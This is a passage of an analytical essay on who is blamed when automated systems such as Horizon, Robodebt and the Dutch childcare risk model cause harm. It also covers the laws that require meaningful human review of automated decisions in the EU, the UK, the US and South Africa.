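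In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard the appeals of 42 people whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013. It quashed 39 of the convictions and dismissed three appeals, in which Horizon's figures had not been essential to the prosecution. The distinction is important for assigning blame fairly, because a faulty system does not make every accused user innocent. But the court repeated in *R Post Office Limited v White* (2022) that there was no basis for a prosecution where the only evidence of a shortfall was unreliable Horizon data.

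The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* describes the volume that Williams published in July 2025. The headline is accurate for named individuals, whom Williams did not blame, but he did hold the Post Office and Fujitsu, as institutions, and a number of people connected to them responsible for "wholly unacceptable behaviour". He left the evidence about who knew what to later volumes, and the law forbids him to rule on civil or criminal liability. His first volume concentrated on the harm. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon, and although Williams could not definitely establish the cause, he considered the connection a real possibility.

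The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologised the same day. He said in a Post Office statement (2025), "Lots of people made choices over two decades", which accurately describes the problem of many hands without identifying anyone.

In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said in July 2026 that the other five volumes would be published together but were still some months away. He must first write to everyone he intends to criticise, explaining the substance of the criticism, and consider their replies. He had sent these letters for two of the five volumes. This procedure is fair and far more careful than the one used to convict the postmasters, who had to answer charges without seeing the evidence against the software.

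Police investigating the Post Office Horizon scandal had 15 suspects by the end of November 2026 and had interviewed 12 of them under caution (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). The investigation's commander had said earlier in the year that it would need 210 investigators to have its files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, but it had 135. Compensation has moved faster. By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received a total of over £1.7 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The payments recognise that the Post Office wronged these people without requiring any particular manager to explain why.

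### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The department compared the earnings recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. It had long made such comparisons, but before Robodebt a discrepancy only started an inquiry. A compliance officer would review the file, contact the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, ask the employer for details. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year, the ones most likely to contain an overpayment, according to an extract from the Royal Commission's report reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023).

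Robodebt used the tax figure as the main evidence of a debt, although neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Recipients received an income total and had to prove it wrong. If they did not, the department could automatically raise a debt, with a possible 10% penalty, according to another extract published by Self-Employed Australia.

The tax office held annual totals, whereas the benefit depended on income in each fortnight. The department's solution was income averaging, which spreads a year's earnings evenly over the fortnights. Take a woman who earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing while on benefit. Averaging gives

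$$\frac{26{,}000}{26}=1{,}000 \text{ dollars in every fortnight,}$$

so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income each time she claimed.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit's rules. Suppose it pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. With no income she was entitled to the full A$600. On the averaged figure, she was entitled to only

$$600-0.5\,(1{,}000-200)=200 \text{ dollars.}$$

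The apparent overpayment is A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 over 13 fortnights, and a 10% penalty would bring it to A$5,720. She owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it works worst for casual and seasonal workers, who are especially likely to move on and off benefits. To defend herself, the woman would have to find payslips that might be several years old. A compliance officer could once have asked her employer for them.

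The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). At the earlier rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed about 19 years to examine one file per person. The department could pursue debts on this scale only by dropping this check, which would have exposed the false debts.

### The warnings from Robodebt's staff

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, was concerned in 2014, before the robodebt scheme began, that officials were putting the proposal forward without testing. Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, told the Royal Commission she knew by about September 2016 that the department was applying averaging to more people than it had previously intended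 (*Top staff 'resistant' to Robodebt overhaul*, The New Daily, 2022).

Frontline staff saw the individual errors. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. The Canberra Times reports that nobody acted on her warnings and that she retired in mid-2017. Anonymous public servants told the Commission that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

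*More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes submissions in which other anonymous staff went further, saying they had known that the debt recovery was illegal and that their bosses had known too. The submissions became public years after the scheme collapsed, so hindsight may have made the staff more certain than they had been at the time. Taylor's warnings are harder to discount because she gave them while the scheme was running.

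An officer who knew that a debt was probably false did not have the power to stop the Robodebt Scheme. Investigating debts had once been the officer's job, but the new procedure left that work to the recipient. An officer who warned her managers had done most of what she could. One who recognised a false debt and told the recipient nothing about how to challenge it would deserve some blame, though less than the people who had designed the procedure. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme devoted part of its report to how administering the scheme affected staff.

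The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government then agreed to a class-action settlement, reported in the news to be worth between A$1.2 billion and A$1.8 billion.

### Consequences for senior officials

The Labor Party promised a royal commission before the 2022 election and called one soon after winning. The former prime minister Scott Morrison told it that he had not been privy to discussions between departments that identified the scheme as unlawful. The Commission still found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled when he took the proposal to it as minister. Morrison rejected that finding.

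After the Commission reported, the public service commissioner investigated 16 public servants. Kathryn Campbell, the former head of the Department of Human Services, was the most senior official whose case became public. The commissioner found that she had breached the code of conduct 12 times, according to The New Daily (2024). She had failed to seek legal advice, to inform the responsible minister and to respond adequately to criticism and whistleblowers, and had created a culture that kept the scheme from scrutiny.

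AAP reports that officials told the commissioner's investigation they had behaved ethically because they followed the rules. The commissioner replied that they should have considered whether the scheme was sound and fair. Following procedure is a reasonable defence for an officer who had no say in it, but a much weaker one for a senior official who could have asked whether the procedure was lawful and then changed it.

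Campbell had already resigned, so the commissioner could publish his findings but not demote or dismiss her. The public servants' union complained that nobody at the top had faced meaningful consequences. In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six referrals from the Royal Commission, but it reversed that decision in February 2025.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

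The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. It used a risk model to help choose whom to investigate. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, reports that the model treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit, and that the government had presented it as an objective replacement for caseworkers' discretion. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the model gave them no reasons for the scores.

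The consequences were so severe because of the tax authority's strict reading of the law, not because of the model. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. A parent who could not prove a small part of these payments could lose the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €9,000 and could not document €500 of its own share might have to repay all €9,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

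If the rule had been more lenient, a family the model wrongly selected would have faced an unpleasant check and perhaps a small bill. A fair model would have selected parents differently, but under the same rule the tax authority would still have ruined them over minor mistakes. O'Sullivan calls the affair a prime example of a statistical model pursuing financial recovery with no instruction to protect due process. That places too much responsibility on the model, since the courts and legislators could have softened the rule without changing the software.

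Officials also used their discretion badly, treating whole groups of parents as suspects for using the same childcare agency. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in one of these group investigations and should compensate the parents. Her managers set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020.

A Dutch parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents in the childcare benefits scandal had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It criticised ministers, parliament, the civil service and the administrative courts, which had each made, applied or failed to correct the strict benefit rule. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021 to take political responsibility, two months before an election. Rutte stayed on as caretaker and later led the next government. When a whole cabinet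 resigns, it acknowledges that the state was at fault, but voters learn little about which minister or official should have acted differently.

### "The system decided" and "a person decided"

When an automated system produces a bad result, an organisation may claim that the system acted on its own, or that a human in the loop made the decision. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that blaming a supposedly autonomous system and using a person as a moral crumple zone amount to the same thing, because both shift responsibility away from the organisation.

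Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. No employee had taken part in the conversation, so the airline had no operator to blame. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible.

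Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's recruitment software, and all of them rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminated unlawfully, including by using gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. Workday replies that its software only evaluates qualifications and that employers choose the candidates. On 22 June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed the case to proceed, so Workday must answer the claims, but the ruling does not establish that they are true.

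Montgomery objects to Workday's defence on the grounds that reviewers see a recommendation without the reasoning behind it and are under pressure to get through many applications. The company's records then show a human approval, but not whether refusing was a practical option. This fits the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches, but it may not fit the employers that rejected Mobley. Hiring records could show whether those employers regularly interviewed applicants whom Workday's software had ranked low, which would mean they were making real choices. If recruiters never opened those applications, the ranking decided the outcome.

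The examples also do not show one institution switching between the two explanations. Air Canada was using a chatbot, whereas Workday sells software to others, and each gave the explanation that suited its position. Australia's aged-care department comes closer, because it forbade assessors to change the algorithm's result and then attributed wrong results to what the assessors had entered.

Horizon does not fit either setting, because an organisation that treats a system's output as fact has no need to discuss who made a decision. The Post Office presented Horizon's output as reliable evidence of what postmasters had done. It never claimed that the software had made a decision or that postmasters had approved one. Robodebt used tax data in much the same way, as evidence that recipients had to rebut.

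Officials can also use confusion about a system to avoid blame. For a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Of rules and trust*, Galdames (2023) interviewed officials at several levels of Chile's Institute of Social Services, which uses algorithms to decide whether people qualify for pensions and other benefits. Officials had less discretion than before, and it was unclear who had authority over the algorithms or how they worked. Galdames concluded that these conditions led officials to avoid blame.

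He had expected officials who felt more accountable to be warier of the algorithms, but these officials favoured them. He argues that evaluations and audits gave them a reason to trust the system. They may also have found a uniform result easier to defend to an auditor than a personal judgement. The interviews come from one agency, so it is hard to tell these motives apart.

### What made blame move up

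The table compares the three public failures.

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the fault | Fujitsu staff; some Post Office employees knew or should have known | Compliance officers and some managers | Legal adviser and her managers |
| Who could have stopped it | Post Office managers | Department heads and ministers | Tax authority, legislators and courts |
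| Who was blamed first | Postmasters | Benefit recipients | Parents |
| Who was blamed in the end | Post Office and Fujitsu; individuals still under investigation | Senior officials and ministers | The cabinet and other state institutions |

Complaints alone did not change who was blamed. Postmasters complained for almost two decades before the High Court ruled in their favour, and Taylor's warnings changed nothing. As long as the organisation that made the accusations also judged the complaints, it could treat each complaint as an excuse or an isolated mistake.

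Combining the cases made it harder to blame individual postmasters. One postmaster with a shortfall might be a thief, but it is much harder to believe the same of hundreds who describe similar errors. The 555 claimants could also share the cost of a long court case that few of them could have afforded alone. Robodebt recipients brought a class action for similar reasons. Large numbers are not enough, however. The Post Office had already accused hundreds of people without drawing the obvious conclusion that its system was at fault, so somebody outside the organisation had to compare the cases.

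That outsider also needed the power to obtain documents. The Robodebt Royal Commission found so little direct evidence of what had happened that it had to reconstruct events from emails and briefing papers. Palmen's memo helped establish that the Dutch tax authority had received a clear warning. Without such papers, a senior official can say nobody told her, and the most recent document may well be the one a frontline employee signed. A written warning therefore protects the person who gives it, even when managers ignore it.

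Politics also helped expose these failures. The Australian opposition had an electoral reason to investigate the government it later replaced, and British and Dutch members of parliament took up the complaints of people their governments had harmed. A private insurer's customers may have no comparable political support, which makes the court-ordered disclosure in the UnitedHealth case more important.

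These cases are a poor guide to how often blame moves up the hierarchy, because inquiries follow failures that somebody has already exposed. A smaller organisation could accuse a dozen employees on the basis of faulty software, and if they all resigned or paid, nobody outside might ever hear of it.

### Whether the moral crumple zone fits

Horizon supports Elish's idea more strongly than her own cases do. The pilots and plant operators she describes had made some mistakes during real accidents, whereas many postmasters had made none and were blamed for losses that existed only in the software's figures. They could not inspect the system or correct those figures, and they could lose their branches if they refused to accept a shortfall. Their convictions protected Horizon's reputation for years, as Elish says a moral crumple zone does for a technology.

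Robodebt and the Dutch affair fit the term less well. The first people blamed there were benefit recipients and parents, whom the system was supposed to serve and who were not operating it. Stretching the term to cover them would hide an important difference, because an operator is blamed for failing to control a machine, whereas these families were accused of cheating. Frontline staff had a different complaint, that managers ignored what they reported and left them to deliver debts that some of them believed were false.

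The three cases also show that the first assignment of blame can be reversed. The Therac-25 inquiries came early enough to spare the technicians much of the blame, but by the time the courts accepted that Horizon was unreliable, many postmasters had already served their sentences, lost their businesses or died.

When blame moved up the hierarchy, it reached institutions sooner than individuals. The Post Office apologised and the Dutch cabinet resigned. According to Services Australia, the Australian government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. An institution can do all of this while the people who ignored the warnings keep their pensions and, in some cases, their jobs. The postmasters, by contrast, personally faced charges and debts, and some went to prison.

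## What the law requires of human reviewers and whom it holds liable

Lawmakers in many countries require a person to take part in automated decisions. Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

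All 20 documents that restrict solely automated decisions are laws or bills. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but require protections for the people affected. The usual protection is a right to ask for a human review afterwards. Green objects that people must first suffer the harm and then know enough to ask for a review.

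Most of the 14 documents about discretion are not laws, and ten of them concern American risk scores, either those used in criminal justice or the one used by Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing on the condition that judges kept discretion over how to use them. The courts therefore treated judges' freedom to disagree with the scores as a reason to accept them, whether or not judges used that freedom well.

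The documents that require meaningful input are meant to prevent rubber-stamping, but none of them defines "meaningful input". Green infers from them that reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. He doubts that even this would be enough, given how often reviewers fail, and warns that such policies let agencies and vendors shift accountability onto low-level staff.

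Since Green's survey, the European Union has passed its AI Act, then only a proposal, and its highest court has ruled on what counts as an automated decision. Britain has rewritten its own rule on such decisions, and American states have passed laws on insurance denials. The newer rules are more specific about what a reviewer must be able to do.

### How much a person must contribute

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

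Read literally, Article 22 gives organisations an incentive to add a nominal reviewer, because a decision is no longer "solely" automated if a clerk presses a button. European data protection regulators reject this reading, and their guidance requires oversight to be more than a token gesture.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company could have properly explained the refusal to the applicant, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not made, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had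 calculated the score.

Under the judgment, what the later decision-maker actually does matters more than their job title. A national court has to determine how much weight that person gave the score, and an override rate alone cannot show that. More informative evidence would include how much time staff had, which records they could open and what happened when they disagreed with the score.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can also make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement.

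The Act allows more automation than the GDPR. Organisations may fully automate most decisions that have significant effects, provided they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. A British organisation therefore has less need for a token reviewer than an EU one, although claiming that a person was meaningfully involved would still let it avoid these safeguards.

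A right to human intervention is of little use if the person who intervenes has little power to change the decision. The Universal Credit claimant whose employer reported the wrong wage could demand that someone look at her case, but an official who could not change the figure could do little more than confirm it.

Canada's directive on automated decisions sets requirements for federal agencies according to a decision's likely impact. In the 2021 version that Green examined, decisions with "high" or "very high" impact required specific points for human intervention, and a person had to make the final decision. Such a rule makes clear whose decision it is, but the Dutch student-grants officials also formally made the final decision.

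### Three positions under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. It sets separate duties for the organisation that develops a system (the "provider") and the one that uses it (the "deployer").

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse a result in a particular case, and stop the system. An agency that bought a high-risk system with no way to reject a result, as in Australian aged care, would have trouble meeting this standard.

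Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but the article sets no minimum time.

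The Act imposes no duties or fines on the employee assigned to oversee the system. Breaches of the duties above can cost a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined. The employee can still be blamed after a failure, because the deployer can produce records naming her as the person it trained and gave authority to stop the system. If the training or the authority existed only on paper, the same article supports her defence.

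These rules are not yet in force for most of the systems relevant here. The National Law Review reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers systems used in migration and access to essential services. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

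Some systems will remain outside the rules even then. The Act lists software that helps to examine asylum claims as high-risk, but not software that chooses where refugees live. It lists the pricing of life and health insurance, but not decisions on claims. A program that only applies rules written by people, like Cigna's list of codes, may not count as AI under the Act.

### A doctor's judgement or a doctor's signature

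American rules on health insurance are more precise about what a reviewer must read. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software cannot rely only on data about groups of patients.

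Other states have passed similar laws. Texas bars automated systems from making adverse decisions, in whole or in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. This wording would cover a nurse's draft as well as a computer's output.

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's records and to have a suitable clinician review any proposed denial. In guidance issued that February, the Medicare agency told insurers that they could use software to predict the length of a patient's stay, but could not end payment based on the prediction alone. The dispute over nH Predict is about much the same practice.

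These laws give clinicians more than a formal sign-off role, because a doctor who never opens the file cannot comply with SB 1120. A patient's lawyer can also look in the activity logs for evidence of whether the doctor opened it. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and does not prohibit output targets. An insurer can still allow a doctor only four minutes per review, and her signature now certifies that she considered everything the law lists. If she did not, she is in a worse legal position than before, while the insurer may have changed nothing except its written policy.

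The laws also apply only once someone proposes a denial, whereas a case manager at naviHealth could shorten a stay earlier by not asking for more time. The inspector general's figures, which date from five months after the Medicare rules took effect, offer a rough check on those rules. Insurers were still reversing nearly all the nursing-home refusals that patients appealed, so the rules may have reduced the number of bad refusals but had not stopped them.

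### British benefit reviews and the promise that staff decide

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review, which checks whether the payments are correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department says a member of staff will always decide each selected case. The permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said the model helps officials prioritise cases.

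The assurance covers what happens after selection, not how much human judgement goes into choosing the claimant. In the Dutch childcare affair, officials also examined the families that the model had picked. Whether British law requires meaningful human involvement in the selection depends on whether being selected is itself a "significant decision". The department could argue that a review changes nothing until an official acts on it. A claimant could reply that the review is intrusive and threatens the income she lives on.

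The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, so about 790 of every 1,000 people reviewed would have a correct claim. That figure covers reviews in general and does not measure the new model's performance. A fair test would compare how often reviews find errors in claims the model picked and in claims picked at random. The group also says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

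The department defends the programme by citing £1.7 billion in incorrect payments prevented, a figure that covers all the reviews, not just the trial. It also says that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential so that people cannot use them to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but reviewers who do not know the criteria either may take the selection itself as a sign of fraud. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong needs to be able to close the case without justifying their disagreement with the model.

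### South Africa's automated grant checks

In South Africa, the High Court rejected a vetting process with very little human involvement in the first decision. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to adults with almost no income. People could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then compared applicants' details with government databases and asked banks how much money the applicants had received.

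Anyone who had received more than 624 rand in a month could lose the grant. For example, a woman might earn 300 rand from washing clothes and receive 500 rand from her sister to buy shoes for a niece. The bank check counts 800 rand and the system refuses her, although she has only 300 rand to live on. When stricter rules took effect in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The rules also lowered the income limit, so the checks alone did not cause the fall.

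In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) declared the regulations behind both checks unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, and the judge called it absurd to expect poor applicants to update the government's records. He found the "fully automated" bank check unfair and unreasonable because it ignored the purpose of a deposit. SASSA had called the check a blunt instrument in its own reports. The judge defined income as money someone receives regularly from work, business or investments, which would exclude the 500 rand for the shoes.

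South Africa also has a data-protection law that prohibits solely automated decisions by default, but the judgment rests on the constitutional rights to equality and social security. Relying on those rights let the court examine the rules themselves. Under a data-protection test, the agency might have complied by having a clerk approve each refusal, even though the clerk would have seen the same bad data.

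Human reviewers on an independent tribunal heard the appeals, but applicants could not submit evidence they had left out of the original application, and the online form had no way to upload extra information. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the organisations that brought the case put the databases' error rate at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99%. The rejection rate does not prove that the tribunal was careless, because its members could hardly discover that a deposit was a loan if applicants were not allowed to tell them. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow.

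The judge also criticised the regulations for giving officials "unfettered discretion" to resolve conflicts between the two checks. This criticism is hard to follow, because he also wrote that the bank check took precedence, which would have left officials little to decide. His final order contains no separate ruling on the point, presumably because he had struck down both checks, which left no conflict to resolve.

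The order would bring frontline staff back into the process by letting people apply at SASSA's offices, and it would allow new evidence on appeal. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley concludes that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves but need monitoring. The ruling supports this reading. The judge agreed that such a large programme needs safeguards against fraud, but objected to safeguards that excluded eligible people to save money.

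The ruling is not final. In March 2025, Twala gave the government permission to appeal (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends a High Court order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, when the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. The judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). They had not given judgment by late November, and the social development department was waiting for their decision before completing a permanent income-support policy (allAfrica, *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*).

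### When the employer pays

The defendants in the grant case were two ministers and an agency, and lawsuits over automated decisions usually name similar defendants. In common-law countries, an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. The employee can be liable too, but claimants generally prefer to sue a defendant who can pay. Germany's constitution transfers an official's liability to the state, which can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

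This weakens one motive for blaming staff. A company may protect its software's reputation by publicly blaming a claims reviewer, but it will probably still have to pay if it blames the reviewer in court. English law allows an employer to try to recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held a lorry driver liable to repay his employer's losses after he negligently injured his father, a colleague. Employers rarely use this power.

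An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee did something wrong. The Universal Credit caseworker did nothing wrong, so the claimant would need a case against the department itself, such as a breach of data-protection law or an unlawful decision on her claim. The GDPR places its duties, and liability for compensation, on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, not on an employee who follows its instructions. When no employee was at fault, the claimant has to prove a fault in the design or management of the system, but the organisation holds most of the evidence.

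### When the vendor pays

A vendor is harder to hold liable. The applicant has no contract with it, and its contract with the deployer may limit its liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect can sue the manufacturer without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, such as a benefit that a family loses because of faulty software.

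Claimants may do better by showing that the vendor in effect took part in the decision. SCHUFA lost on that point, and the job applicant suing Workday in the United States is making a related argument. If that argument succeeds, a vendor can no longer count on avoiding legal responsibility for a decision because a customer's clerk made it.

### When the individual answers

Professional regulators can discipline individuals even when the employer pays any damages. Doctors, nurses and social workers have duties under their licences that an employer's instructions do not cancel. In 1997, an Arizona appeals court allowed the state medical board to review an insurer's medical director who had refused to authorise gallbladder surgery, because his refusal was a medical decision. On that reasoning, a doctor who signed denials without reading the files could face review by a medical board. Clerks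 and most caseworkers have no such regulator, so discipline is left to their line managers.

A South African adoption case, which involved no software, tests how far official instructions protect a professional. The social development department's guidelines required an investigation before an adoption could go ahead, although the law did not. The Supreme Court of Appeal found the guidelines unlawful but left in place an order referring the social workers' conduct to their professional council, according to UA.News' *South Africa’s appeals court finds adoption barriers unlawful*. One social worker had recommended placing a child with grandparents without meeting the child or the prospective adoptive parents.

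The case suggests that a professional who relies on an official procedure should expect questions about the parts of the work she controlled. The Citizen's *Court backs women's right to choose adoption* reports that officials also shared the mothers' private information with people the mothers had not wanted involved, and the guidelines can hardly explain a failure to meet the child. The referral therefore does not mean that professionals are punished simply for following bad rules, and the council might still clear those referred.

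Criminal law seldom applies to a reviewer who merely made a mistake. Serious offences generally require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and a wrong benefit refusal rarely causes the kind of harm that leads to a prosecution. The Uber safety driver was charged because someone had died and she had not been watching the road. Office staff are at greater risk of prosecution if they falsify a record or give false evidence, and a reviewer who certifies that she read a file she never opened could come close to falsifying a record.

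### Refusing and reporting

The law gives more protection to staff who report a fault than to staff who refuse to apply a result. In Britain, a worker is protected if she reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a breach of the law, a danger to health or a miscarriage of justice. Dismissing her for the disclosure is automatically unfair. EU law protects people who report breaches in listed areas, including data protection. Once they show that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but its duties on deployers of most high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

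These protections have limits for frontline staff. A worker who complains only that a lawful formula is too harsh may not be reporting any breach. The remedy is usually compensation awarded by a tribunal after the harm is done, and by then she may have lost her job.

An employee who refuses to act is in a weaker position, because employees normally have to follow lawful and reasonable instructions. Refusal is safer when the instruction is illegal. California prohibits employers from retaliating against employees who refuse to take part in breaking a statute. Because of SB 1120, a California doctor whose insurer told her to sign denials on medical necessity without looking at the files could refuse on the grounds that signing would break the law.

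The same protection would do much less for a doctor who opened every file and fell behind her target, as Debby Day did at Cigna. Her employer could say it was disciplining her for slow work and had never asked her to break the law. To win, she would have to show that nobody could meet the target and still read what the statute requires. The insurer would hold most of the records that could prove this.

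## Ways to match the responsibility of staff to their control

Cigna held Debby Day responsible for finishing her reviews on time, but it also decided how long each one should take. An organisation can better match responsibility to control by giving staff more control, which for Day would have meant more time, or by holding the managers who choose the system and set the targets responsible for the resulting errors. Most organisations could do both, but Green warns that giving staff more control can weaken efforts to hold managers responsible. If reviewers became very good at catching errors, critics would find it harder to argue that an agency should never have adopted the system and to hold its leaders to account.

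### What reviewers need besides authority

Giving staff the authority to override a result, or to stop it from taking effect, changes little on its own. Polish job-centre counsellors had this authority but rarely used it. By contrast, Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline staff, who could check the original records, rejected many more results.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what else reviewers need. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar in Germany of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. To detect a problem, reviewers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, they need authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible at that moment. By these criteria, the Polish counsellor lacked time and had reason to be unwilling, while the Australian aged-care assessor could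 see a wrong result but had no authority to change it.

The framework also divides oversight into three levels. A radiologist who corrects one AI-generated report is overseeing the tool in real time. A system designer who notices that the tool's accuracy is drifting, and has it retrained, is overseeing it at the systemic level. At the third level, a compliance officer enforces laws and contracts. A person at one level can pass a problem to someone at another, which would have helped the Universal Credit caseworker, who could not correct the wage herself.

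Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template that an organisation fills in before using a system. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case showed that two people formally shared the job of overseer, so each might leave a problem to the other. They do not report testing whether the template reduces errors, and an agency could fill it in without changing anything.

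Staff time is probably the largest expense. The child-welfare teams in Douglas County spent about 12 minutes on each report. At that pace, 1,000 cases take 200 hours, compared with 67 hours at the four minutes Cigna allotted to requests for advance approval. An agency that cannot pay for the other 133 hours could review a random third of its cases properly instead of reviewing all of them badly. This would still expose frequent faults, but nobody would review the other two-thirds, and the people in those cases would depend on an appeal. Insurers in California cannot do this, because state law requires a clinician to decide every medical denial.

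Reviewers also benefit from looking at the evidence before they see the system's answer. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision first. The Douglas County teams worked in this order and then mostly ignored the score, so the method can make reviewers more independent without making them better at using advice. It may still protect them from blame, since mock jurors were much less likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

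Training has limits, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm on the grounds that it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Staff may also lose the skill to judge them. Gaube and colleagues cite research on the risk that doctors become less skilled at colonoscopy after working with AI. An agency could counter this by having staff decide some cases without the system, which would also give it a baseline for measuring what the system adds.

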